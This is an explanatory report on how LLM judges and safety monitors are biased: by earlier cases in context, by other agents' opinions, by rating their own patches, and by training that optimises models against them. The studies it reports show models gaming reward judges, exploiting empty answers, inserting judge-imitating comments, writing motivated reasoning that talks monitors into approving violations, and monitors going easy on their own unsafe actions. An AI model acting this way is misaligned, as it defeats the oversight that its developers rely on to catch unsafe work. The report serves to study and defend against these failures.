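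When the past cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy, the effect of recorded decisions fell to 9.0 points, with an interval that reached zero. The effect of the facts remained at −22.3 points. If the two effects add, past cases with correct decisions produce net assimilation of about 15 points when they are near-copies of the current request, and net contrast of about 13 points when they are near-copies of a different one.

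A conversation that covers a series of unrelated patches is closer to the second arrangement. Yao and colleagues also had DeepSeek decide three clear cases before a borderline one in the same conversation. It approved the borderline request 9.4 points less often after three approvals than after three denials, though the interval, from −26.8 to 5.4, includes zero. The direction matches the shuffled proposals and Sid-Ali's figures once they are on a single scale. Ahmad and colleagues found the reverse in a small judge, which accepted more answers when most of its worked examples were acceptances. Carry-over can therefore make a judge either repeat its earlier verdicts or depart from them, and a developer has to measure which happens in a particular system.

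Recorded decisions had a large effect partly because the requests were close calls. Changing the decisions moved approval by only 4.0 points when the requests were not borderline and the precedents were near-copies of a different request. A company also wants some assimilation to precedents, since two nearly identical borderline requests should usually get the same answer. But a wrong decision in the records can lead to more wrong decisions.

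### The opinions of other models

AI agents often work in groups, reading one another's answers before giving a final one. A judge that sees the whole discussion may give a different score because the discussion changed the answer, or because it changed the judge's view of the same answer. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, separated the two by having judges rate each final answer with and without the discussion in view. The total change in score then has two parts:

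total change = (final answer, discussion hidden − first answer, discussion hidden) + (final answer, discussion shown − final answer, discussion hidden)

If a judge gives the first answer a 4, and gives the revised answer a 2 with the discussion hidden and a 3 with it shown, the total change is −1. The revision made the answer two points worse, but seeing the discussion led the judge to add one point back, so the total shows only half of the decline.

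Four small open models answered questions from three benchmarks, then answered again after reading the views of six invented people. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, a classifier measured how strongly the final answers supported a particular wrong claim. Average support was 14.2% when the models answered again without seeing any views, 32.6% when all six people made the claim, and 9.0% when all six gave the correct answer. Wrong opinions therefore shifted support more than correct ones did. Giving one of the six people a title such as "team leader" raised support for a unanimous wrong claim from 25.5% to 39.7%.

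Six judges then rated the truthfulness of the final TruthfulQA answers from 1 to 5. For each judge, Guerra and colleagues estimated a number, γ, that is positive if showing the discussion raises ratings when the six people are right and lowers them when they are wrong. For Mistral-7B, γ was +0.64, so seeing six correct opinions multiplied the odds of a rating above any given level by about 1.9. For Gemma-2-9B, γ was −0.33, so the same opinions multiplied those odds by about 0.7. Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini also had negative values, and Qwen2.5-7B showed almost no effect on this benchmark. Averaging across these judges could hide the effect because some of their shifts would cancel out.

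These numbers don't show whether a judge sides with the majority. A negative γ means the judge gives higher ratings when the six people are wrong. The judge could be accepting a false claim that the answer copied from them (assimilation), or a correct answer could look better beside six wrong ones (contrast). Separating the two would require comparing answers that agree with the group to answers that don't.

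The discussion can also contain relevant evidence. If another agent points out a real security flaw in a patch, the monitor should take it into account. The invented people in the experiment made short claims without arguments, which left out most of this kind of evidence, so the experiment measures how judges react to opinions more than how they use good reasons.

### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to judge each case in a fresh context. Sid-Ali recommends this for important decisions but warns that it costs more, because the software can't reuse stored computation as it can when a conversation continues.

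Judging each patch in a fresh call can require little extra computation. Suppose the rubric is 1,000 tokens long and each of 50 patches is 500 tokens. One continuous conversation with a KV cache processes 26,000 tokens, ignoring the verdicts. Fifty fresh calls process 75,000 if they reread the rubric each time, but only 26,000 if they reuse the stored keys and values for the rubric. A conversation without a cache processes about 690,000 tokens, because the model rereads every earlier patch at each turn.

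Separate calls can also improve accuracy. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compared judging a rubric's criteria one at a time with judging them all together. Judging them together was cheaper but less accurate in seven of eight settings, and it made the smaller of two judges more permissive.

If fresh contexts are too expensive for every case, Sid-Ali suggests using them only for cases where the judge's token probabilities show uncertainty. This protects the verdicts that are individually most likely to change. But in the example of 10,000 patches, it would not prevent most of the changes, because about 360 of the 500 changed verdicts were in cases where the monitor had seemed certain.

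A fresh context can also remove evidence. A coding agent might spread an attack over several patches that look harmless separately, and a monitor that sees only the latest patch could miss the attack. The company can keep the agent's earlier actions in the prompt and delete the monitor's earlier scores. This would not remove all carry-over, because the facts of earlier cases can affect a verdict even without the earlier verdicts.

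Removing old scores and labels from the judge's input takes almost no effort, and the company's software can still store them and combine them with the new score later. Telling the judge to ignore them is less reliable. When Kapetanovic and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to disregard the metadata on one summarisation task, its scores shifted by −0.46 points, compared with −0.43 without the warning. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made the shift larger, at −0.63. The same warning worked much better on the compliance messages, where a wrong label no longer reduced average accuracy. A developer would have to test such a warning on each task.

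When material such as a discussion between agents may be relevant, Guerra and colleagues suggest that a judge could first rate the answer without it, then report whether seeing it changes the rating. The two ratings should come from separate calls, or the first will become a prior score for the second. This doubles the number of calls but shows an engineer how much the discussion affected the rating.

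Past decisions are harder to remove because consistency is the reason for retrieving them. Yao and colleagues had a model decide each past case again before the judge saw it. When a quarter of the stored decisions were deliberately wrong, this check reduced their main measure of error by 31–50%, short of the planned 70%, partly because the checking model also made mistakes. A later analysis that counted only the influence of the wrong records gave a better result. When the wrong decisions were in the cases most likely to be retrieved, the deviation fell from about 40 points to 5–10. Removing the recorded decisions altogether left a deviation of about 17 points.

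Mixed ordering is easy to use, but the evidence for it is weak. Sid-Ali had three small models judge all 21 items on a topic in one conversation, either sorted from good to bad or with good and bad items interleaved. In the sorted version, the share of "no" answers rose from 7% near the start to 100% by the fourteenth position. But the clearly bad items also began there, so an unbiased judge would have produced a similar rise. The average departure from verdicts given in a fresh context was only 1.5 points in the sorted version and 11.6 points in the interleaved one. Balanced histories in the main experiment also moved verdicts well away from the fresh-context ones.

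Random shuffling is more useful when a developer wants to compare two coding agents over thousands of patches. Neither agent's patches then systematically follow better or worse ones, so the effects of neighbouring patches largely average out. Shuffling doesn't remove these effects from a decision about one patch, because the score still depends on which patches happened to come before it.

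## Models judging their own work

The company with the coding agent could save money by having the agent check its own patches. The agent has already read the code, so asking it for a risk score takes only one more message. But this also tells the judge, directly or indirectly, whose work it is judging.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own output over other models' by more than the quality warrants. Self-recognition is the ability to tell its own output from other output. A judge can show self-preference without self-recognition, for example if it rates long answers highly and also writes them. Self-attribution bias is a tendency to rate an action more favourably when the conversation implies that the judge took it. Experimenters measure this bias by keeping the action the same, so differences in style or quality can't explain it.

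### Measuring self-preference

In *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had three models judge summaries of news articles. GPT-4 was the best at recognising its own summaries. All three models were most accurate at telling their own summaries from human ones, and they also favoured their own most when the alternative was human-written. The researchers reported that the better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it favoured them.

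A judge may also prefer its own work because it is better. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), AI agents wrote research papers and scored one another's. Claude Code gave its own papers an average of 4.6 and those of another agent, Kimi Code, 3.2. Kimi Code gave its own papers 5.0 and Claude Code's 6.2. One agent looks vain and the other modest, but both thought Claude Code's papers were better, and Kimi Code was more lenient with everyone. Wu, an alignment researcher, suggested a comparison that cancels differences in both quality and severity, by subtracting the average score the two judges give each other from the average they give themselves:

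(4.6 + 5.0) / 2 − (3.2 + 6.2) / 2 = 0.1

By this measure, the two agents hardly favoured themselves at all.

Uncertainty can also look like self-preference. A judge that can't solve a problem may choose between two answers almost at random, and will then often choose its own wrong one. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On mathematics problems it had got wrong, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answer a 54% chance of beating a correct one, and gave other models' wrong answers about a 34% chance. Only the 20-point difference reflects self-preference, and that estimate is based on 20 problems.

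Across all their experiments, this control removed about 90% of the measured self-preference. GPT-4's preference for its own news summaries disappeared and even reversed. But there were large exceptions, such as Llama-3.3-70B, which still favoured its own wrong answers by 23 points on MMLU, a benchmark of knowledge questions.

Judges can also favor their own work when the criteria are objective. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked judges whether programs would pass particular tests, then ran the tests. GPT-5 wrongly predicted that its own programs would pass 38% of the tests they failed, compared with an average of 1.9% for programs by unrelated models, a ratio of 20. Part of this gap arises because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues counted only tests that both GPT-5 and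 another strong model had failed, the ratio fell to between 5 and 12, depending on the other model.

Some of the remaining gap may come from repeated mistakes rather than favouritism. If GPT-5 misread a problem when it wrote the program, it may misread the problem again when it judges the program. A monitor with this weakness would still let the faulty patch through.

Pombal and colleagues also tested whether self-recognition mattered in nine open models. On the programming tests, when judges recognised a failed program as their own, they were 1.88 times as likely to pass it as one they hadn't written, compared with 0.72 times when they didn't recognise it. It is unclear whether recognition causes the leniency, because a judge may be more likely to claim a program that it already rates as good.

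The newest study found self-preference in every judge it tested. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question, without names. For each answer, they compared the rank from the model that wrote it with the average rank from the other seven:

bias = average rank from other judges − rank from its own judge

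The measure compares the rank a judge gave its own answer with the rank the other judges gave that same answer, so the answer's quality cancels out. On average, judges placed their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did, ranging from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A simple count of wins would have been misleading, because Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of competitors, but the other judges also ranked it first.

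This measure can't distinguish a judge's preference for its own answers from a preference for a certain kind of answer. If GPT-5.6 Sol favors a particular style of evidence and writes in that style, it will rank its own answers higher than other judges do, even without identifying them as its own. Ansari and colleagues had not yet compared the rankings with doctors' judgements, so a judge that disagrees with the others could sometimes be right.

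### Rating the same action as one's own

Khullar and colleagues ruled out taste as an explanation by keeping the work the same and changing only its place in the conversation. They tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They used the new-context format, where the action appears unlabelled in a user's message; the follow-up, or "previous-turn", format; and a "same-turn" format, where the model produces the action and rates it in a single response.

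One test was on-policy, meaning each model judged patches it had written. The researchers chose programming tasks that a weaker model had failed, to get plenty of wrong patches.

The AUROC for telling correct patches from incorrect ones fell from 0.99 in a new context to 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. The judge ranked a random correct patch below a random incorrect one in about 1 of 100 pairs in a new context, and in about 11 of 100 in the same-turn format. Scores rose more for incorrect patches than for correct ones, which narrowed the gap between the two groups.

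The bias also affected decisions. In one setting, a monitor was five times more likely to approve a patch that followed the planted unsafe advice when the conversation implied that the monitor had written the patch.

In a simulation where an AI assistant could leak confidential documents by email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new context and 0 when the same leak appeared as its own action. Large shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. An earlier version of the work, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, found that models forced to click a phishing link rated the action 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

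Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating the risk of code, and found that more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. Longer reasoning sometimes weakened it, perhaps because the conversation then looked less like the one in which the model had written the patch.

The strongest bias seems to require both the model's own work and a conversation that presents it as such. In the coding tests, the bias was usually much smaller or absent when the researchers put another model's patch in place of the judge's own. This suggests that the bias doesn't arise only because the follow-up question invites kinder ratings or because an earlier patch makes any judge more lenient. Familiarity can't fully explain it either. Models may favour text they find predictable, but a model's own patch is just as predictable in a new context, where the researchers' post,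 *Self attribution bias when AI monitors go easy on themselves*, reports little leniency.

There were exceptions. Models also underrated the risk of some computer actions they had not generated. When essays they had not written appeared to be their own, three of the ten models judged the essays less harmful on average, and seven judged them more harmful.

These results pass the verdict test for contamination, because changing the authorship cues changed the score of an identical patch. Khullar and colleagues did not examine activations, so it is unknown whether the cues put different judges, or even the same judge on different patches, into a common internal state.

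### Why tests on fixed examples overrate a self-monitor

Developers usually test a monitor on a fixed set of labelled cases so that they can reuse the cases for every model and prompt. Most of these cases are off-policy, written by people or other models, so the test would mostly miss self-attribution bias. In the programming experiment, the AUROC on off-policy patches was 0.99 in both the previous-turn and same-turn formats, as high as in a new context.

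This comparison is uncertain because the paper's text names Claude Sonnet 4 as the monitor, but the caption of the matching figure describes GPT-5 rating its own patches and Claude Sonnet 4 rating GPT-5's. If the caption is right, the off-policy figures come from a different monitor, which might be better at the task. The fall from 0.99 to 0.89 on the model's own patches doesn't depend on which is right. The researchers also compared many pairs of models and found the largest shifts when a model judged its own work.

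Suppose the company tests the follow-up format on dangerous patches by another model, and the risk scores average 8 with a standard deviation of 1.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 9% of the patches score below the threshold of 6 and get through. In use, the agent judges its own dangerous patches and scores them 1.5 points lower, so the share that gets through rises to about 37%. The original test would not have revealed this increase because it didn't include the agent's own patches.

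The same problem affects "confessions", in which a model reports its own misbehaviour after giving an answer. Wu, who uses the previous-turn format for confessions, asked the researchers whether models go easier on themselves in that format, and concluded from the researchers' results that models do. The bias may matter less for Anthropic's self-assessment method, in which Claude mainly answers questions about the user's request, not its own conduct.

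### A study in which labels did matter

Khullar and colleagues also tried telling the judge who had written a patch. They presented the patch in a new context and described it as the judge's own, as another model's, or without naming an author. Each judge's average scores under these conditions usually stayed within half a point of one another on the 10-point scale. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion.

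The experiment avoided differences in writing style by having models choose from existing text instead of writing their own. Ten models each chose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200, each one sentence long, and repeated this 30 times. A simple classifier could still identify the model from its choices about half the time, compared with 10% by chance. The same ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence.

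Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best. Chae and colleagues statistically controlled for the quality of each model's selections and each judge's severity. They also excluded two judges that gave almost everything one of two neighbouring scores. The average self-preference was then 0.003 points.

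The exclusion matters because the estimate with all ten judges was 0.18. When the researchers allowed self-preference to differ between judges, the 95% interval ran from −0.08 to 0.44, and the judges varied widely. The data therefore don't show that models generally prefer their own work, though particular models might.

In the second experiment, Chae and colleagues paired each of a judge's own selections with one from another model that the judge had scored almost equally. They showed the judge each selection twice, labeled once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model". The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points over the "other" label, and false labels had as much effect as true ones.

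Compared with no label, six of the ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label and lower scores under the "other" label. Claude Opus 4.7 mainly raised scores for work labeled as its own, while GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for work labeled as another model's. On average, the "own" label added about 0.15 points and the "other" label subtracted about 0.28, so most of the gap came from marking other models down.

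The effect was weaker in a smaller test on research proposals, where the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points on a 10-point scale. The label also raised scores for novelty and excitement but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

### Explaining the conflict

The two studies' results are more similar than their conclusions suggest. A shift of 0.43 points is about 7% of the distance from 1 to 7, and the shift for research proposals is about 2% of the distance from 1 to 10. Differences of up to half a point on Khullar and colleagues' scale are at most 5% of its range. Chae and colleagues ran 4,800 labelled evaluations in their main experiment to test whether labels have any effect, while Khullar and colleagues compared the effect of labels with the much larger effect of placing a patch in the model's own turn. Labels could have a small but real effect in both studies.

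The task may account for some of the remaining difference. A set of story ingredients has no correct score, so a label can influence the judge more than it can when a patch has an obvious security hole. The weaker effect on research proposals fits this idea, but the quality of a proposal is also a matter of opinion, and Chae and colleagues did not test code.

The wording of the labels could matter too. In another part of their study, Ansari and colleagues showed judges the name of the model behind each medical answer, and self-preference fell slightly, by 0.09 places. A name is a weaker cue than "your own" because a judge may not know which name is its own, and names also allow the other models' reputations to influence the judge.

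Higher stakes might make judges more careful and so less sensitive to labels, but neither study varied the stakes while keeping the task the same. The leaked documents at least show that high stakes don't protect a judge when the conversation itself implies authorship.

The use of on-policy work explains less than it seems to. Chae and colleagues had judges score their own selections, but always in a new context and never as something the judges had said earlier. The study therefore didn't test the arrangement in which Khullar and colleagues found the largest effects. Both studies did test judges on their own unlabelled work in a new context, and both found little average leniency there.

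Ansari and colleagues found self-preference when judges ranked competing answers written in full prose, which gives a preference for their own style more influence. Pombal and colleagues found much stronger self-preference when judges compared two outputs than when they scored one at a time.

### Whether a model is right to trust its own work

An agent might have good reason to rate its own patch higher. It may have considered a risk that would worry a new reader and found that the risk doesn't apply, in which case the higher score would reflect knowledge rather than bias.

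If an agent has useful private knowledge about its patches, it should be better at telling the correct ones from the incorrect ones. In Khullar and colleagues' experiment it was worse, with its score falling from 0.99 in a new context to 0.89. The first score left little room for improvement, but useful knowledge can't explain the fall. In the previous-turn format, the researchers also inserted the patch without the reasoning that had produced it, so the model couldn't consult that reasoning. Chae and colleagues' judges were just as generous to selections that only appeared to be theirs, about which they could have had no private knowledge.

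The objection is stronger for long sessions, which neither study covered. An agent that has run the software's tests has information about its patch that a new reader lacks. The company can keep this advantage by sending a separate monitor the test results but not the conversation in which the agent wrote the patch.

A model can also find its own mistakes when it reviews its work in a new context. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, gave models 116 programming problems and then had a reviewer correct each program in a separate call. GPT-5.5 solved 71.6% of the problems alone and 84.5% after reviewing its own programs. Claude Opus 4.7 stayed at 91.4%.

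There is weaker evidence that a new session is better than the original one for this kind of open-ended review. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code, documents and scripts and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. On a measure that combines errors found with false alarms, a new session scored 28.6% and a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, which is not a significant difference. A second review in the original session scored lower, at 21.7%. Song first reported a clear advantage for new sessions over a single review, but withdrew that claim after finding that one set of records could not be verified. The model also hadn't made the planted errors itself, so the experiment may have missed much of the bias that on-policy work produces. Song cites research by Tsui on errors that models did treat as their own. On average, 14 open models failed to correct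 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they could correct when the same errors came from someone else.

### What the company should do

The company should send each patch to a monitor in a new call, as part of a user message, without saying who wrote it. The monitor then can't share the agent's KV cache, so it needs more compute. It can still be the same model as the agent, since Khullar and colleagues found that most of the leniency came from the format. Self-preference becomes a greater risk if the monitor has to compare several agents' patches, but scoring each patch separately would reduce that risk.

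The patch itself can carry some of its author's influence. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a task in which every reviewing model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the description of the change both said that it worked as intended. The company can withhold the agent's description of its patch from the monitor, but comments are part of the code, so the rubric should require the monitor to check them against what the code does.

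A separate reviewer can also judge poorly. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models reviewed code that either met a request or rested on a wrong assumption about it. The lenient reviewers accepted 77–95% of the wrong versions, and the strict ones rejected 41–58% of the correct versions. Using another company's model as the reviewer does not always improve results either. Xiang and colleagues found that the share of problems solved rose from 71.6% to 89.7% when Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed GPT-5.5's programs, but fell from 91.4% to 82.8% when GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's.

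The company therefore has to test the monitor on patches from the agent it uses, in the exact format it will use in deployment, and set the blocking threshold from those scores. It should repeat the test with new patches whenever it changes the model behind the agent or the monitor. Otherwise, patches that were on-policy when collected can become off-policy after an upgrade, and the test will again overstate how well a self-monitor performs.

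## What happens when the judged model is optimised against the judge

When an angry message about an invoice shifts the monitor's scores, the error is accidental. The sender had no interest in the patch, and the message is as likely to come before a safe patch as a dangerous one, so such errors partly average out over many cases. But if the company trains its coding agent on the monitor's scores, or has the agent write a hundred patches and keeps the one with the lowest risk score, it selects for any irrelevant feature that lowers the score. The resulting errors don't average out, because they all make the patches look safer than they are.

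### Who can influence a judge

The judged model has the most direct route because it writes the case, including code comments and any reasoning that the monitor reads.

Other people and programs can write documents that the judge reads, such as web pages, bug reports and notes from earlier checks. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested judges that could use tools to verify an agent's work. They added one false note to the judge's context and attributed it to an authority. The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, even though the judge had collected decisive evidence. In 67–75% of the harmful changes in the two Claude judges, the judge checked the work, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note.

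An agent can also influence the monitor more slowly, through earlier turns. When it submits many patches in one conversation, the earlier patches become part of the context in which the monitor reads each later one.

Training data offers another route, through the judge's weights. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of a reward model trained on data in which the good answers are mostly long and the bad ones mostly short. The model may learn to reward length, even where extra length no longer improves an answer. This can happen by accident, but someone who supplies training comparisons could also cause it on purpose.

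### How selection favours bias

Suppose a judge gives each piece of work the score

S = Q + B

where Q is its quality and B is an irrelevant bias, such as the effect of a confident tone. Higher scores are better here, unlike the monitor's risk scores. Q and B are independent and follow bell curves with an average of zero. Q has a variance of 1 and B has a variance of v.

A high score can come from high quality, a favourable bias or both. For bell curves, the expected contribution of each is proportional to its variance, so the expected bias of work with score s is

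E[B | S = s] = s × v / (1 + v)

The scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + v). If someone picks the highest-scoring of n pieces, its expected score is therefore √(1 + v) × m, where m is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard bell curve. Putting this score into the formula gives

expected bias of the winner = m × v / √(1 + v)

With v = 0.25 and n = 100, m is about 2.51. The winner has an expected bias of 0.56 and an expected quality of 2.24, so a fifth of its score advantage is bias. A piece chosen at random would have an expected bias of zero. The judge's scores correlate with quality at 0.89, so it would do well in an ordinary test.

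Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, provide a simple approximation for larger selections:

m ≈ (0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

For 10,000 pieces, m is about 3.85, which raises the winner's expected bias to 0.86 and its expected quality to 3.4. Under these assumptions, harder selection always improves the work, though by less than the scores increase.

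Gao and colleagues found that real reward models can do worse. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As they selected answers more strongly with a smaller model, the large model's scores for those answers first rose and then fell, which independent, bell-shaped errors can't cause.

A rare but large error in the judge can make the best-scoring patch worse when there are more patches to choose from. Suppose one patch in a hundred contains a phrase that adds five points to its score, and the judge otherwise measures quality perfectly. The best-scoring of ten patches has an average quality of about 1.4. The best-scoring of a hundred averages only about 1.1, because there is a 63% chance that at least one contains the phrase, and such a patch almost always gets the highest score regardless of its quality. A test on a hundred random patches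 would probably include only one or two with the phrase, so the developer could easily overlook the problem.

The simple model still describes the useful part of optimisation well. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label up to 300,000 comparisons and trained much smaller reward models on them. The improvement in true reward was roughly proportional to

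√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K measures how far optimisation has moved the model's outputs from their original distribution. The same pattern arises from choosing among independent draws from a bell curve. Because the useful limit on K grows with the logarithm of M, doubling it takes roughly the square of the number of comparisons.

### Reinforcement learning needs no intent

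In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a prompt, a judge scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Each step starts from the model that the previous step produced, so small advantages accumulate. Training can reinforce answers that the judge overrates even if the model has no information about the judge's weakness and no plan to exploit it, as long as the model happens to produce such answers often enough.

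Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted which weakness a model would exploit first. They looked at 14 kinds of empty answer that contain no solution but that some judges accept as correct, and calculated an "exposure" for each:

exposure = responses per step × share with the pattern × share the judge wrongly accepts

With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of them and fools the judge 60% of the time earns about 3.1 undeserved rewards per step. One that fools the judge 90% of the time but appears in only 1% earns about 2.3, so training should reinforce it more slowly.

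The researchers trained a small model on mathematics problems against seven judges. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the model first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure, while the pattern that most often fooled the judge came first in only six. But the researchers had added the patterns to the model's earlier training because it almost never produced them naturally. Without this addition, they saw no exploitation within 300 training steps.

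A more accurate judge was not always safer. One judge was 97.9% accurate on ordinary answers, yet the model exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model exploited a judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three runs. The more accurate judge did worse on a few empty patterns that a normal accuracy test would hardly include.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The training method compares each answer with others to the same problem, so when most honest attempts fail, an empty answer that the judge accepts scores higher than most of the others. Such an answer received about 2.6 times as much reinforcement on hard problems as on easy ones. A company that trains its agent on bugs the agent can rarely fix should therefore expect more exploitation than it sees on easy bugs.

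Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge by adding a bonus for an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise in the answer. This let them separate the bias from the rest of the score. Models learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. They tended to find a bias sooner when its feature was already more common in good answers than in bad ones, probably because training reinforced the feature along with the good answers.

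Training with a planted bias could leave the model worse than it was before training. On a medical benchmark, the original model scored 42.8. It scored 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

### Motivated reasoning

Training can also produce text that misleads a judge that had no part in the training. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model, to reason in writing before answering. They trained one version to comply with harmful requests and another to prefer an immediate payoff to a larger delayed one. They then gave each version a set of principles that required the opposite.

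As training went on, the models broke the principles more often, and their reasoning increasingly twisted the principles to support the choice they had learned to make. Howe and Carroll call this motivated reasoning. Such reasoning may accurately record how a model reached its answer and still mislead a reader, because it was directed towards that answer from the start.

To test the effect on oversight, the researchers used the original Llama model as a monitor and asked it whether each response followed the principles. The monitor judged every response twice, once from the answer alone and once from the answer and reasoning together. The researchers counted the cases where it correctly found a violation from the answer alone but approved the response when also given the reasoning. This number rose during training in all five settings.

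In the running example, the agent might write a patch that sends customer data to an outside service. The monitor scores the patch 8 when it reads only the code. When it also reads an argument that the data will help engineers fix bugs faster, it scores the patch 5, and the company's software lets the patch through.

The rise doesn't show how much the reasoning hurt the monitor overall, because Howe and Carroll didn't count cases where reasoning helped it catch a violation it would otherwise have missed. The models also broke the principles more often later in training, so the monitor had more violations to get wrong. Each test set had only about 60 cases, and they ran each experiment once. In the main experiment, they also asked the model to say which answer it believed was right before it considered the principles, which may have encouraged it to justify that answer. With a stricter prompt,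 motivated reasoning usually still increased, but less steadily.

When Howe and Carroll used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the monitor, the reasoning misled it in no more than two of 60 cases, and the number did not increase during training. This monitor was more capable, but it also came from another company and reasoned before it answered, so size may not be the only explanation.

### When more context helps

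Some of an agent's reasoning is self-serving, but honest reasoning can help a judge understand an action. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) measured how much reasoning helps and misleads a judge, using agents that carried out tasks on websites. It rewrote the agents' reasoning but kept their actions and the screenshots the same. False claims of progress made GPT-4o accept 20–30 percentage points more of the failed tasks. A more confident style, without new claims, had a smaller effect, typically 5–10 points.

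Removing the original reasoning made judges recognise fewer of the tasks that agents had completed, by up to 13 points for one model, probably because the actions were harder to interpret without an explanation. Warning judges not to trust the reasoning reduced the effect of false claims on GPT-4o from 27 points to 18, but strong warnings also made judges reject more successful work. The judges seem to have become stricter without getting much better at telling real progress from claimed progress.

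Extra context is most useful when the judge can check it against something the agent did not write, such as the results of a test the company runs itself. It is riskier when it contains the agent's own account of what happened or why an action is acceptable. Access to evidence does not guarantee a correct judgment, since Brown and colleagues' judges gathered the evidence and still deferred to a false note.

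As with discussions between agents, the company could score each patch with and without the agent's reasoning, and send the patch to an engineer if the reasoning lowers the risk score a lot. Howe and Carroll point out that a small monitor persuaded by the reasoning is unlikely to refer the case to a larger one. Comparing the two scores doesn't require the monitor to be uncertain. However, good explanations would also trigger some reviews.

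### What stronger judges change

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared a weak and a strong judge as the source of reward. Each judge marked answers against a list of criteria. At regular intervals, the researchers used three frontier models to check criteria that the judge had just begun to mark as satisfied.

On medical questions, all three models rejected 39% of the weak judge's new credits early in training and 65% by the end. For the strong judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. The two judges made similar kinds of mistake, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, but the weak judge made about seven times as many.

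A stronger judge can't correct for what the criteria leave out. Even when the model was trained with the strong judge, models that graded with the rubric preferred its answers, while models that graded without the rubric preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. If the company's rubric rewards a patch for handling many possible errors and doesn't mention needless complexity, a better monitor may reward complicated patches more consistently.

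Developers may also lack a judge stronger than the model they are training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics with the smaller Flash Lite as its judge. The judge's scores kept rising after the model's accuracy began to fall. The model learned to insert comments that imitated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them.

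### Defences

Developers can retrain the judge on examples of its own mistakes. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) searched for short, ordinary-looking responses that a judge wrongly accepted, then trained the judge to reject them. In reinforcement learning with the original judge, the model collapsed into giving answers that the judge wrongly accepted in five of ten runs on one mathematics dataset and three of ten on another. With the retrained judge, this happened in none of the ten runs on either dataset.

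The variety of examples can matter more than their number. For a different judge, a random sample of the mistakes left wrong acceptances on new examples at about 32%, while a sample balanced across nine kinds of mistake reduced them from 30% to 10%.

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) describes methods that add comparisons to a reward model's training data, designed to separate quality from an irrelevant feature. If good patches in the original data usually have long descriptions, a developer could add pairs in which the better patch has the shorter description. The developer has to know or guess which features are misleading the model.

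Kenton and colleagues kept the judge the same and added a critic. One copy of the model wrote a solution, another argued that it was wrong, and the judge read both. Training rewarded the critic when the judge rejected the solution. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% when training used the correct answers, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of declining. This matters more than the higher peak for tasks without known answers, because a developer doesn't have to guess when to stop training.

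The critic could exploit the judge too. In early experiments it won almost every time by writing at great length, so the researchers had to limit its critiques to 150 words. Asking the judge to compare two solutions led to faster exploitation than asking it to judge one, although comparing might seem easier.

Stricter grading instructions can show how much of a score comes from unsupported claims. *OPD Before RL* (2026) regraded a trained model's answers with instructions to quote supporting text for each criterion and give no credit for merely claiming to be correct. The average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Some of the drop may be because the stricter instructions lower scores for any answer, so a developer would also need to use them to regrade answers from before training.

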